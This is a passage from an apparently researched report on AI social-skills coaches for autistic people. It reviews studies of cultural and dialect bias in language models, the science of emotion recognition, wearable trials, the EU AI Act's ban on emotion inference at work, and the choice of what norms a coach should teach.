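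Models show a similar gap in conversational style. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) tested whether models could pick replies that people in eight countries would accept in professional and personal settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 62.5% for both the United States and the Netherlands, and 50% for India. Judging by the percentages, there were only 48 conversations per country, so the gap is about six conversations.

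A reply can be courteous and still break a local rule. *We Politely Insist* (2025) examines *taarof*, Persian ritual politeness in which people often decline an offer before accepting it. In one scenario, a colleague at a company in Iran offers to share their lunch. The AI model thanks the colleague and says it would love some, without first declining. A user who learned this reply from a coach could come across as forward.

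### Sounding professional

Coaches and chatbots also change how people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 118 Indian and American participants to write with or without AI suggestions. The researchers chose topics to bring out the participants' cultural practices and values. The suggestions drew the Indian participants towards Western writing styles and saved them less effort than they saved the Americans.

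In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) asked five small open models to make texts "more professional & grammatically correct", including texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. The models removed 71.5% of the politeness markers the researchers tracked, such as "kindly" and "respected sir", and 37.1% of the distinctive vocabulary.

The models removed 53.1% of markers across all types. The paper's headline figure is only 10.3%, partly because it also covers gentler prompts, and possibly because the average includes texts that had no markers. No speakers of these kinds of English judged the results, so it is unclear how much they would have minded. Some might want "do the needful" removed from an email to a client in Chicago, while others would find the new version cold. Asking the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice reduced the average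 loss by 29%, so a coach could at least offer that option.

Writing a draft before asking a model to edit it may not protect a person's style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models asked to edit a finished text changed it throughout, whereas a human copyeditor normally makes small, targeted changes. In the paper's randomized trial with 100 participants, people who relied heavily on a model to write an essay felt they had lost much of their creativity and voice.

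Dialect can also affect how a model judges the speaker. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that all the models it tested were more likely to match lower-prestige jobs with speakers of African American English than with speakers of standard American English. Larger models and models trained with human feedback showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice. Current models may behave differently, but a developer could not confirm this by asking a model what it thinks of Black Americans.

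A coach that scores "professional" speech could therefore mark down a clear and friendly reply because of its dialect, then attribute the low score to poor social skills. A Black autistic user might spend weeks practising empathy when the coach had marked them down for their grammar. Spoken coaching carries a similar risk with accents. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) cites research in which voice assistants led people to soften their accents.

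Some users will still want to learn the standard version, because interviewers and managers can be prejudiced. A coach can teach it honestly by telling them whether a phrase is hard to understand or whether some managers just look down on it.

### Passing the interview and doing the job

An interview coach is likely to teach whatever interviewers reward, which may have little to do with the work. In *Enhancing Socio-pragmatic Skills among Professionally Qualified Workers*, Holmes, Marra and colleagues (2009) collected New Zealand employers' opinions of skilled migrants. One employer wondered whether migrants would be too subservient to senior people. Others complained that their Chinese and Korean employees were too direct, and a consultant said the same of Germans and Dutch people. A recruitment manager said that employers find it easy to hire people like themselves, and that this decides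 many interviews.

These remarks are old and are better evidence about the employers than about the migrants. But a coach trained on such interviewers' decisions would learn to reward candidates who resemble the interviewers. An autistic candidate for an accounting job could raise their score by rehearsing small talk and eye contact without getting better at accounting.

To show that interview practice leads to good work, a developer would have to follow candidates into their jobs and compare them with people who prepared in another way. Higher mock interview scores or more job offers would not be enough. Keeping a job is also a separate problem from getting one. Curry and colleagues cite a study in which close to a third of 315 autistic adults had been fired at some point.

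*New Zealand's Language in the Workplace Project* (Marra, Holmes and Riddiford, 2009) describes a broader, human-taught course in Wellington that gives skilled migrants 12 weeks of training, including six on a work placement. In one exercise, learners act out asking a boss for a day off, then compare their version with a transcript from a real office and discuss whether the conversation would go the same way in their own country. They also practise steering interview questions towards what they have to offer. The teachers want them to choose their own style, knowing how colleagues are likely to react to it.

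Between 70% and 80% of participants later found work that better matched their qualifications. The course had no comparison group, and the mentored work placement may have mattered more than the lessons.

### What employers need and what they owe

Employers have good reasons to expect some things of everyone. A restaurant owner needs to know today whether anybody will cover tomorrow's shift, and a hospital needs to know when a nurse is too tired to work safely. Both messages have to be clear and timely, but there are many acceptable ways to word them.

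An employer that pays for a coach may also want things that are less good for the employee, such as fewer complaints or more people agreeing to extra shifts. If it sets the scoring standard, the coach could give "Yes, of course" the top mark as a reply to any request from a manager. The employer might also see the scores. Curry and colleagues warn that technology meant to explain the workplace to a worker can expose the worker to the employer. They argue that such tools should be accountable to the worker, and that employers should state their expectations before anyone suffers for missing them.

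In many countries the law requires employers to make some of the changes. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers with at least 15 staff to make reasonable accommodations for a qualified worker's known disability, unless this would cause undue hardship. Britain's Equality Act 2010 imposes a similar duty to make reasonable adjustments. For an autistic employee, these might include written instructions or plain feedback on what to improve. An employer does not generally have to remove an essential part of the job, so a receptionist would still have to deal with visitors. Paying for a coach might be a useful adjustment, but it might not be enough if the main problem was a manager who gave vague instructions.

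These rights are hard to use when the worker has to start the process. Curry and colleagues cite research in which autistic workers said they had to identify and request adjustments themselves, often without knowing what they were entitled to. When a user keeps asking how to interpret a manager's hints, a coach could mention that they may be able to ask for written instructions, and help them draft the request. It should also explain that asking may mean disclosing a disability, which can bring stigma as well as support.

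The employer could make many of these requests unnecessary. Setting up a workplace coach properly requires someone to write down how staff are expected to refuse a shift, report a danger or ask for time off. The employer could give that list to all staff, including those who never open the app.

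## Tools that read emotions from faces and voices

Some tools label a colleague's frown with an emotion, such as "angry", to help an autistic employee understand it, which an employer's written list of expectations can't do. The employee is unlikely to catch a wrong label, because someone who could check it would have little need for the tool.

### How a frown becomes a label

Emotion-reading tools record a person with a camera or microphone, then measure movements of the face, such as a lowered brow, or the pitch, loudness and pace of the voice. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, scores each emotion on a fixed list, and the tool reports the one with the highest score. Some tools interpret other people's emotions for the user. Others record the user, who practises until the software classifies their smile as happy.

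The classifier learned its categories from recordings that already had labels. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* (Inagaki, Ito and colleagues, 2022) used two collections of photographs, one from Sweden and one from Japan, of people posing happiness, fear, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust and a neutral face. The labels in such collections record which expression each person posed. In other collections, viewers decide what each face expresses. Neither method establishes what the person in the picture felt.

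*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) advises readers of emotion research to replace the word "accuracy" with "agreement". The same change clarifies a software maker's accuracy figure. If software is "90% accurate", its labels matched the emotion that people were posing, or that viewers thought they saw, 90% of the time. The score therefore depends on the posers' habits or the viewers' judgments, and it assumes that a feeling has a recognizable face.

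### Does a face show what someone feels?

Barrett and colleagues found only weak evidence that people reliably show an emotion with the expected facial expression. They describe a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. On average, people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% by emotion. That average is above chance, but a tool that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most cases.

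A tool that treats scowling as a sign of anger would also label people angry when they aren't, because people scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Nobody knows how often this happens, since most studies didn't report how often a facial expression appeared without the emotion. Much of the older support for universal expressions comes from tests in which people match a posed face to a short list of words. When researchers offered other options, people described scowling faces as "determined" or "puzzled". A classifier without a "puzzled" label can't give that answer.

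Even professional actors don't consistently use stereotypical facial expressions to portray emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotion categories with moderate consistency: fear, happiness and surprise.

A watch that measures sweat or pulse can't reliably tell which emotion someone is feeling. When someone is angry, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same, and it rises in other emotions too. Barrett and colleagues report that no pattern of bodily changes reliably identifies an emotion across studies.

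Other researchers reply that the field has studied too few expressions and too few people. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to look for links between expressions and situations such as weddings and sporting competitions. They found that 70% of the pattern was the same across 12 world regions.

In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues had 5,833 people in six countries photograph themselves copying expressions from 4,659 pictures. The participants rated each expression using a list of 48 emotions and mental states. A neural network trained on the results distinguished 28 dimensions of expression, with strong evidence that 21 were universal. Several of the researchers work for Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software,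 and a list of 48 words still steers people towards naming an emotion. But the study is far larger than most of its predecessors and covers much more than six stereotyped expressions.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Brooks and colleagues state that they studied what faces convey to viewers, not whether an expression proves what the person feels. Cowen and colleagues linked expressions to events, which doesn't show what people felt, since a guest can smile at a wedding while miserable. The evidence therefore better supports a coach that tells its user "many people would take that face as annoyed" than one that says "your colleague is annoyed".

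### Accuracy across cultures

A classifier can be less accurate on faces unlike those it was trained on. After training on the collection of Swedish photographs, the software labelled 76% of new Swedish faces correctly, but only 41% of Japanese ones. After training on the Japanese collection, it labelled 75% of Japanese faces and 50% of Swedish ones correctly. Random guessing would be correct 14% of the time. The Swedish-trained software often labelled neutral and angry Japanese faces as sad.

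Culture may not explain the whole drop, because the two collections could differ in how the photographers directed people. Inagaki and colleagues used an old network design and only 60 people from each collection. A modern classifier with more varied training data might do much better. A buyer should still ask for results on people like those the user will meet, since a tool with a good average score can still fail this badly on one group.

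*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that people produce emotional expressions in largely universal ways, with some cultural variation. In one exception, Japanese students watching stressful videos masked their feelings with smiles when a high-status experimenter was in the room, while American students' expressions were the same with or without the experimenter there. A tool analyzing a team's faces as it listens to its manager could easily misclassify that kind of smile as happiness.

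People from different cultures may also judge the same face differently. According to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, people in Western societies commonly associate broad smiles with competence, while people in Eastern cultures may associate them with naivety or incompetence. A coach that taught everyone to smile broadly could therefore harm some users' chances in an interview.

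### Autistic and non-autistic faces

If autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, as the double empathy thesis holds, a classifier trained on one group may misread the other. Research on human viewers gives some idea of the size of the problem.

Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015), in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, took stills from videos of 15 autistic and 12 non-autistic adults posing six emotions. Fourteen autistic and 13 non-autistic viewers saw each still for less than a second and chose which of the six emotions it showed. On average, they identified 54% of the non-autistic expressions and 51% of the autistic ones. Autistic viewers found the autistic faces just as hard to read as non-autistic viewers did, which suggests that autistic people don't share an alternative set of expressions. With non-autistic faces, autistic viewers were clearly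 worse than non-autistic viewers only at recognizing anger (36% correct against 59%).

More precise measurements do show some average differences. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness, both silently and while speaking. They transferred the movements to a common avatar so that differences in face shape would not distort the comparison. The autistic participants relied more on the mouth and less on the eyebrows to show anger. Their smiles were less exaggerated and did not reach the eyes.

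Some of the variation may come from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions that is common among autistic people. In Keating's study, participants with more alexithymia made angry and happy expressions that were harder to tell apart. The two studies are compatible if autistic people's expressions differ slightly from the majority's on average but also vary considerably from person to person. Both studies used posed expressions, however, which may differ from the ones people make at work.

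*Do you feel me?* comes closer to ordinary conversation. Its 81 participants watched videos of autistic and non-autistic narrators describing emotional events from their own lives, and continuously rated how strongly each narrator felt. The researchers calculated how closely these ratings followed the narrator's own, with 1 as a perfect match. For happiness, the average was 0.87 with non-autistic narrators and 0.78 with autistic ones. For sadness, the averages were 0.91 and 0.86. Anger and fear showed no significant difference. The study had only two narrators of each kind, so the gaps may reflect how those four people tell stories as much as autism.

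Telling listeners that a speaker is autistic may help them recognize the speaker's emotions. Rum, Genzer and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person*, showed 99 non-autistic students a video of an autistic man describing the end of a relationship. Half of the students first heard him say that he was autistic. Those students judged his specific emotions more accurately than the others and were more interested in meeting him, but they were no better at following his feelings from moment to moment. The study used only one man and one story, but telling people takes much less work than building a classifier.

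The effects of a classifier trained on non-autistic faces depend on whose face it reads. If it reads an autistic user's face and judges smiles by whether the cheeks rise, it could mark a happy face as insincere and drill the user to change it. This would be training in masking, even if the app called it emotional expression. If the user wears the device to read non-autistic colleagues, the training data fit better, but its output is still a guess about a feeling based on a movement. The same device could mislead the user about an autistic friend.

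Adding autistic faces to the training data might correct some of the average differences, but it would do less about the variation between individuals. A classifier that learned one person's expressions could be more accurate, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that person-specific analysis may help. But to do this for an office, a tool would have to record every colleague repeatedly and ask them what they were feeling, which few would accept.

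Drilling users with pictures of faces may also do little to help them read emotions in real life. In *Autistic adults exhibit highly precise representations of others' emotions*, Keating, Ichijo and Cook (2023) tested 45 autistic and 45 non-autistic adults with moving dot patterns that represented faces. The autistic adults had more precise mental images of emotional expressions, but this didn't help them recognize emotions, so lessons that sharpen those images may not address the difficulty. Barrett and colleagues cite two reviews in which training autistic people to recognize faces transferred poorly to real life.

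### Emotion-reading glasses

Superpower Glass, developed at Stanford University, was the best-known attempt to move this training into daily life. A child wore Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display, while software on a phone classified family members' expressions. The child received the label immediately and could practise through games.

*Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* reports a pilot study with 14 families and no control group. After using the tool at home for 4 to 19 weeks, the children scored better on emotion recognition and had fewer reported social difficulties. Twelve families said that eye contact had increased, which is a benefit mainly by non-autistic standards.

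Voss, Schwartz and colleagues published the main trial in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2019. They enrolled 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, 89% of them boys, who were already receiving applied behaviour analysis. They randomly assigned 40 to also use the glasses at home for 20 minutes, four times a week, for six weeks. The other 31 formed the control group and continued with their usual therapy.

The children with the glasses gained 4.58 points more on the socialization part of the Vineland scale, a questionnaire on everyday behaviour. This was a modest gain, since the scale has a standard deviation of 15. Results on the other three main measures, which included tests of recognizing emotions, were also better with the glasses, but the differences were not statistically significant.

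Parents supplied the Vineland answers and knew which children had the glasses, so they may have given higher scores because they hoped the glasses would work. The families also spent extra time playing face-to-face games, and the trial had no comparison group that played the games without the software, so the result can't show that the emotion labels helped. It also doesn't show how wearing such a device through a working day would affect an adult.

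*Safety and Lack of Negative Effects of Wearable Augmented-Reality Social Communication Aid* (Sahin, Keshav and colleagues, 2018) covers 18 users, aged 4 to 21, of a rival system on the same glasses. Brain Power, the company behind that system, published the paper, and its staff helped write it. A short safety report like this can reveal dizziness or eye strain, but it can't rule out exhaustion after months of prompts.

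Google stopped selling Glass in 2023. Microsoft, whose software Barrett and colleagues had used as an example of emotion reading, announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature from general sale. It kept the feature for some accessibility uses, such as its app for blind people. Camera glasses can now connect to multimodal models, which process images and sound as well as text, so wearers can ask a general assistant what a colleague's expression means without buying an emotion-reading product. The assistant can take the conversation into account, which older classifiers could not, but it still can't observe what the colleague feels.

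The evidence has not kept up with these products. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* (Sohn, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found only ten eligible studies published up to February 2025 across diagnosis, treatment and support for caregivers. One was the Noora trial, which used text and speech but did not read emotions. Another used videos of 75 children to classify autistic children's emotions from their faces and voices combined. Sohn and colleagues describe most of the approaches as early prototypes and call for proper clinical validation.

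### What constant coaching can feel like

M. Kelter, an autistic writer, objected to wearable coaches before most of these studies appeared. In *The Trouble With "Social Coaching" Tech for Autism*, Kelter responds to a watch that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were developing to report the emotional content of a conversation. Kelter had never worn such a device, but therapists had taught Kelter to interpret body language, follow patterns of small talk and manage eye contact by counting.

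The lessons enabled Kelter to get through small talk, which "is not a minor thing". But applying them took so much concentration that Kelter no longer felt present in conversations, and ended up more tired and more alone. A device that labels emotions might reduce this work, but it might also add to it, because the wearer has to notice the prompt and decide whether to believe it while listening to the colleague.

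Kelter doesn't claim to speak for all autistic people and doesn't blame technology as such. He asks whether a device empowers or conceals autistic differences, and whether autistic people set its goals. An adult who wants help noticing when a friend is upset could choose an emotion-reading tool for reasons that pass this test. Control over the prompts and recordings would not make the labels more accurate, so the tool should also show its uncertainty and describe what it detected. If it reports "she is sad" instead of "her voice got quieter", the wearer may think there is no need to ask the friend what is wrong.

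### The European ban on inferring emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives three scientific reasons for the ban: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability. Barrett and colleagues list the same shortcomings. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

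The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in the same month. They apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't cover a coach that judges the tone of a typed email. They count recruitment as part of the workplace. They also limit the therapeutic exception to certified medical devices and the safety exception to protecting life and health, so an employer can't use either to monitor its staff for stress or burnout.

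In one of the Commission's examples, a call centre may not track its employees' anger through webcams or voice analysis, but it may use emotion recognition for their personal training. The results must not reach the personnel department or affect assessment, promotion or anything else in the working relationship. An employer that bought a voice coach and received the scores would break the ban.

An autistic employee might instead buy the coach, wear it at work and keep the results private. The training example suggests that this is probably allowed if the coach analyses only the employee's own voice.

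Whether the ban applies is much less clear if the coach reads colleagues' faces. The ban covers inferring the emotions of "a natural person" in the workplace, and isn't limited to employers doing so. Read literally, it could cover an employee who uses glasses to read a manager's emotions. Its purpose suggests it shouldn't, because the manager has more power than the employee and is in little danger of being treated unfairly by them.

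The Act also exempts individuals from users' obligations when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. Using the glasses to tell whether a friend is joking at lunch might qualify, but using them to interpret a manager's reaction to a proposal looks like part of the job. The exemption would not protect the seller, even if it covered the wearer. A company that advertised its glasses for reading colleagues' emotions would take a greater legal risk than one that sold general-purpose glasses.

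The medical exception could apply if the coach were a certified medical device and the employee used it for a medical reason, but most social-skills coaches are not certified. Autistic employees would also have to present their need as medical, which some would reject. Data protection law raises a separate question, since the colleagues may not have agreed to the recording.

The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition outside the ban. The proposal did not lift the ban. A maker has to check which dates apply to its product. It can avoid the ban by letting users type what happened and ask what it might mean.

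## Choosing what the coach should teach

A coach that lets users type what happened and ask what it might mean still has to take a position on the convention involved. It can teach the majority's convention as correct, or present it as information about how others may react. It can follow the user's stated goal, or teach the user to say what they need and ask other people to adjust. Or it can coach the non-autistic person instead. A maker can combine these policies, but the coach needs a default for users who haven't asked for anything specific.

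To compare them, suppose the user answers the tired colleague with "Same here. Last week I read one email four times before it went in." The coaches' comments below are illustrative.

### Teach the convention as correct

The coach would tell the user: "Not quite. Your colleague needed sympathy, and you talked about yourself. Try 'I'm sorry, that sounds rough.'" Noora works roughly this way, though Stanford HAI describes its corrections as gentle.

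Teaching one answer is attractive mainly because it is clear. Learners can practise it until it comes easily, but they may freeze if given four qualified answers. The original PEERS course used concrete rules and steps to suit the rule-based way some autistic people think. People can also lose jobs for breaking conventions. Koegel told Dolan that many people who aren't autistic also want to get better at talking to others.

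The verdict is true only in some settings. An autistic friend might have welcomed the story about the email, and a user who has learned that it was "incorrect" can't tell when the rule applies. *Fit-for-purpose Psychological Interventions to Support the Well-Being of Autistic Adults*, a review, notes that social-skills training becomes contentious when it assumes there is one correct way to interact.

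A defender could answer that all teaching simplifies, as when language teachers correct a beginner's grammar without explaining every dialect, and that everybody adapts their behaviour at work. *Reclaiming selfhood* accepts that non-autistic people also manage the impression they make, but distinguishes this from autistic masking, in which people conceal an identity across different areas of life, often because of stigma. Learning one sympathetic phrase doesn't amount to masking, but a few hundred corrections that all favour the same norms might.

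The policy is defensible for a short drill that the user has chosen and that is labeled with its standard, such as "the answer most interviewers expect". *How Long Does it Last?*, a paper on hiring, points out that most employers still rely on interviews, which put highly qualified autistic candidates at a disadvantage. Someone with an interview tomorrow may reasonably want only the expected answer. The policy is a poor default, however, because the maker would need only a few words to say whose standard the coach is teaching.

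### Present the convention as information

Here the coach would say, "Some people will take that as friendly, and others will think you changed the subject. If you don't know how your colleague will take it, you could start with 'Sorry to hear that' and then tell your story." The user still learns the expected phrase, but as an option with a reason for using it.

*Adapting the PEERS® for Young Adults Program for Autistic Adults* (Harker, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes rewording a whole course in this way with help from autistic adults. The original manual has group leaders introduce a role play by asking what the leader is doing wrong, while the new version has them ask what the leader is doing "that could be risky". A "social rule" became a "social strategy you could try". When the group discusses how a role play came across, the suggested answers now describe the other person's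 confusion or discomfort instead of calling someone weird. The team also added a voluntary discussion of when masking or disclosing a diagnosis might help or harm, in which the leader gives no advice.

Twelve autistic adults aged 21 to 68 took the course in two successive groups. The second group rated seven of the nine components as more helpful than the first group had. But the team had also made other changes, such as letting people skip rehearsals. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone's conversations went better.

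Another argument is based on fairness. *Neuro-affirmative support for autism, the Double Empathy Problem and monotropism* (Brosnan and Camilleri, 2025) quotes autistic authors who consider it respectful to provide "equalizing information" about what society expects. Most non-autistic people picked up this information without asking for it.

Clinicians disagree about how much support people need beyond an explanation of social norms. In *Redefining autism in adulthood interventions in and through social virtual environments*, Grillo, Tanini and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians how to support autistic young adults with low support needs, in person and in virtual worlds such as VRChat. They held nine focus groups with 26 clinicians in Italy and interviewed four clinicians in the United States and one in Australia. The clinicians outside Italy tended to offer neurotypical norms as optional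 context. One described explaining a norm and leaving the client to decide whether following it was "worth it" in a given situation. The clinicians in Italy leaned towards structured practice, in which people learn to interpret situations, rehearse skills and move gradually from individual work to small groups.

The difference between the Italian and international clinicians could come from neurotype or recruitment as easily as from culture. All five international clinicians were neurodivergent, while the Italian sample was mixed. The researchers found four of the five on Instagram, where they had publicly said they were neurodivergent. The Italians also rejected the aim of making people look less autistic. The study did not test whether either approach works.

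Still, the Italian clinicians' emphasis points to a weakness in this policy. A user may understand why a colleague would like sympathy and still fail to say anything before the colleague walks away. Grillo and colleagues warn that too little structure can become "abandonment-by-design", while too much can become "normalization-by-stealth". They suggest offering structure as a resource, not a demand. A coach can do this fairly easily by letting the user rehearse "Sorry to hear that" twenty times if they want to, and never calling the other replies wrong.

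A coach can also instruct users through the information it chooses to give. If it mentions a risk after every blunt reply and never after a vague one, users will soon work out which style it favors. It should therefore describe the risks of the majority's conventions too. For example, a colleague who wanted somebody to take over the report may find "I'm sorry, that sounds rough" empty. When the coach says that "many people" would react in some way, it should base that claim on more than a language model's guess.

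### Follow the user's goal

A coach with this policy would first ask, "What would you like to happen here?" If the user wants to comfort the colleague, the coach might suggest asking whether they have been sleeping badly. If the user needs to finish work, it might suggest "Sorry you're tired. I have to get this done, but let's talk at lunch." If the user wants a friend who enjoys swapping stories, "Same here" may already be the best reply.

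The argument for letting users choose what the coach teaches is that they have to live with the result. Letting them choose also avoids wasting their time. In *Social Skills Through an Autistic Lens*, autistic young adults described the harm of programmes that enforced skills they found irrelevant or redundant.

Brosnan and Camilleri describe the Stories Online For Autism app, which they helped to develop. Users choose a specific, measurable goal and write a short story that explains the situation and how to reach the goal. They read the story every day for a week and record how close they are to the goal. Adults and children aged 11 or over could do this themselves, but younger children, from about five, needed a parent's guidance. Users in all the age groups achieved their goals, although a week of self-monitoring is a lenient test. Many of the adults chose goals that weren't social, such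 as completing a task, so a coach that offers only conversation goals may be working on a problem the user doesn't have.

But a user's stated goal may reflect other people's prejudice more than the user's own wishes. The autistic adults in *Toward understanding and enhancing self-determination* masked to counter stigma and gain more say over their lives, but they wanted a society where they could stop. The paper contrasts them with autistic men in earlier research, who said that learning to act in neurotypical ways was a positive experience and increased their autonomy. So if two users both asked a coach to help them "sound normal at work", one could be happy with the result and the other worn down by it.

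A coach can't tell from that sentence which of these users it is talking to, but it can ask what they hope will happen if they sound normal. Someone who answers "people will stop asking me to repeat myself" may only need clearer wording. If the answer is "nobody will find out I'm autistic", the coach should explain how tiring it can be to keep that hidden, and then give the help they asked for. It could ask again after a few weeks. The controls that autistic interviewees asked for, such as a place to state their aim, would make this easier.

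### Teach users to state their needs

The coach could also suggest that the user ask instead of guessing: "You could ask, 'Do you want ideas, or do you just want to tell someone?' If hints are hard for you, you can say that you'd like people to ask you directly when they need something." The colleague then shares the effort of communicating clearly. Both the Italian and the international clinicians in the study by Grillo and colleagues recommended teaching assertive communication.

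Users can use the same skill to ask a manager for written instructions or a quieter desk. Many employers have a legal duty to consider such requests, and a successful one can spare the user from practising a workaround every day.

However, many requests for adjustments fail. In *The experiences of autistic doctors*, 46% of respondents had asked for adjustments at work, but only about half of those had received them. Three-quarters of the doctors who got adjustments found them helpful, so getting them was a bigger problem than whether they worked. Another 29% of respondents had told nobody at work that they were autistic. People with less professional standing than a doctor may find it even harder to ask.

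*Workplace Accommodations and Employment Outcomes Among Employees With Autism*, a systematic review, found that fear of stigma or discrimination repeatedly kept autistic workers from asking for accommodations. This fear is sometimes justified. One participant in *Learning from the Experiences of Autistic Professionals Working in Health and Education* had lost work after disclosing that they were autistic, and others had to explain themselves again whenever staff changed. A coach that told everyone to speak up could lead some of them to lose their jobs.

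Users can reduce the risk by stating a need without naming a diagnosis. Anybody might ask, "Could you put that in an email?" For larger requests, the coach can help the user decide whether to disclose. *Development and Usability Testing of a Web-Based Workplace Disability Disclosure Decision Aid* describes a website that does this, which autistic young people helped design. According to the paper, the considerations include workplace culture, who would be told and the employee's own needs. The coach should go through these without treating disclosure as the brave or honest choice, and should rehearse with the user what to do if the manager says no.

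### Coach the non-autistic partner

Under the last policy, the learner is the tired colleague. The coach would say: "The story about the email probably means you're not the only one. If you were hoping for help with the report, ask for it."

If both people contribute to a misunderstanding, a coach can teach either one. Autistic adults in *Dropping the mask* wanted non-autistic people to accept that several ways of communicating are valid, and to stop interpreting autistic behaviour by non-autistic rules. They found that accepting themselves was not enough if the other person didn't accept them. A developer can also build coaches for both sides. SocialWise, which coaches autistic people, and NeuroWise, which coaches their partners, both list an Albert Tang as first author.

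*NeuroBridge* lets a non-autistic user chat with an AI character who is direct and literal. The user writes a message, and a language model turns it into three versions for the user to choose from. If the user picks a question that begins "Is there a way to", the character asks whether they want to know if the thing is possible or how to do it. A panel then explains both readings and offers a clearer question. Other scenarios cover figures of speech, ambiguous emojis and remarks that come across as blunt.

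A board of three autistic students reviewed the tool at three stages of development. They recommended that the character ask clarifying questions, because they usually do this when they are uncertain. The developers kept the word "autism" out of the model's instructions to avoid triggering its stereotypes, and relied on carefully written examples instead.

Twelve non-autistic people at a university then tried it. On average, they rated their agreement that it had helped them recognize differences in communication style at 5.83 out of 7. The paper reports that all of them described autism as a social difference that "needs understanding by others", but that wording came from the survey. They also tended to agree that social-skills training can benefit autistic people. They did not answer the survey beforehand, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much their opinions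 changed.

Some participants learned the wrong lesson. One came away thinking the character's comprehension was "a bit below average". Others became defensive when the feedback criticized how they handled a blunt message, and one felt they were just playing to the character's "whims". Autistic users of a conventional coach may well feel the same when it corrects them.

In NeuroWise, Tang and colleagues randomly assigned 30 participants to chat with Alex, the simulated autistic partner, with or without coaching. Participants rated two statements before and after the chat. One was that most communication problems would go away if autistic people followed typical social rules, and the other was that people with good intentions don't really need to change how they communicate.

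Agreement fell by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale among participants who received coaching and rose by 0.30 among those who didn't, a statistically significant difference. This is a reason for caution about building simulations without explanations, because a difficult chat with Alex may have left people slightly more inclined to blame autistic people. But the coached participants had just read sympathetic accounts of what Alex was feeling, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

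The paper also reports that coached users needed 37% fewer turns, but its medians, 8 turns with coaching and 11 without, give a reduction of 27%. The published figure may come from the reverse comparison, since the uncoached group took 37.5% more turns. Alex's stress at the end did not differ significantly between the groups. Coached users therefore reached a similar result in fewer turns, which is useful in an argument about dinner, but people don't always want a conversation to be short.

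**The simulated partner's norm.** A simulated autistic partner also reflects a norm, because its maker has decided how autistic people behave. NeuroBridge's character is literal. Alex gets upset when a routine is broken and calms down when the user is validating and offers options. Both portrayals fit some autistic people, but a user who had practised only with Alex might treat an autistic colleague who loves sarcasm and hates fuss as fragile. Most of NeuroBridge's participants found its character accurate, although only three of the 12 said they knew autistic communication in depth. Newer language models could probably play a wider range of characters than the GPT-4o models behind these tools, but the maker would still have to choose the range.

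Neither study measured how its users talked with real autistic people. The closest evidence comes from a study of a training video, without AI. In *Greater Social Interest Between Autistic and Non-autistic Conversation Partners*, Jones, Morrison and colleagues (2021) arranged five-minute conversations between 39 pairs of young men, each made up of an autistic and a non-autistic man who had never met. In 19 of the pairs, the non-autistic man had first watched a 25-minute video with facts about autism and autistic adults' own accounts.

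Both men in those pairs were more interested in spending time together again than the men in the other pairs. The autistic men's greater interest is encouraging because they had received no training. But ratings of the conversation's quality and first impressions of the autistic partner were largely the same with or without the video. The study found only one clear benefit among many measures, so that result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

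In practice, a user who needs help right away can't enrol a colleague in a course, and the people who volunteer for one may be those who need it least. An employer or school can avoid both problems by training everyone. A user acting alone can at least ask the coach to draft a short note to a colleague, such as "If I tell you a similar story, I'm trying to keep you company."

### Norms that protect other people

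If a user asks how to persuade a colleague who has already turned down two dinner invitations, the coach should refuse to help with a third, even though that is the user's goal. It should explain that the colleague has said no, and that asking again could frighten them and amount to harassment. It shouldn't soften this by saying only that "some people" dislike repeated invitations.

People often refuse indirectly, by convention. The colleague may have said "I'm really busy this month", which a literal listener could take as a suggestion to try next month. Refusing indirectly is only a matter of manners, but a user who doesn't recognize the habit can unintentionally break the duty to stop, which protects people. The coach should therefore teach users to treat an excuse with no alternative date as a no, though they don't have to refuse things that way themselves.

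Lessons on consent should also teach users to say no themselves. A coach that constantly rewards warm, agreeable answers could leave someone less ready to object to an unwanted touch. Autistic adults seem to accept this kind of teaching. In *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions*, they overwhelmingly endorsed goals related to safety and quality of life, and rejected normalizing goals such as reducing stimming.

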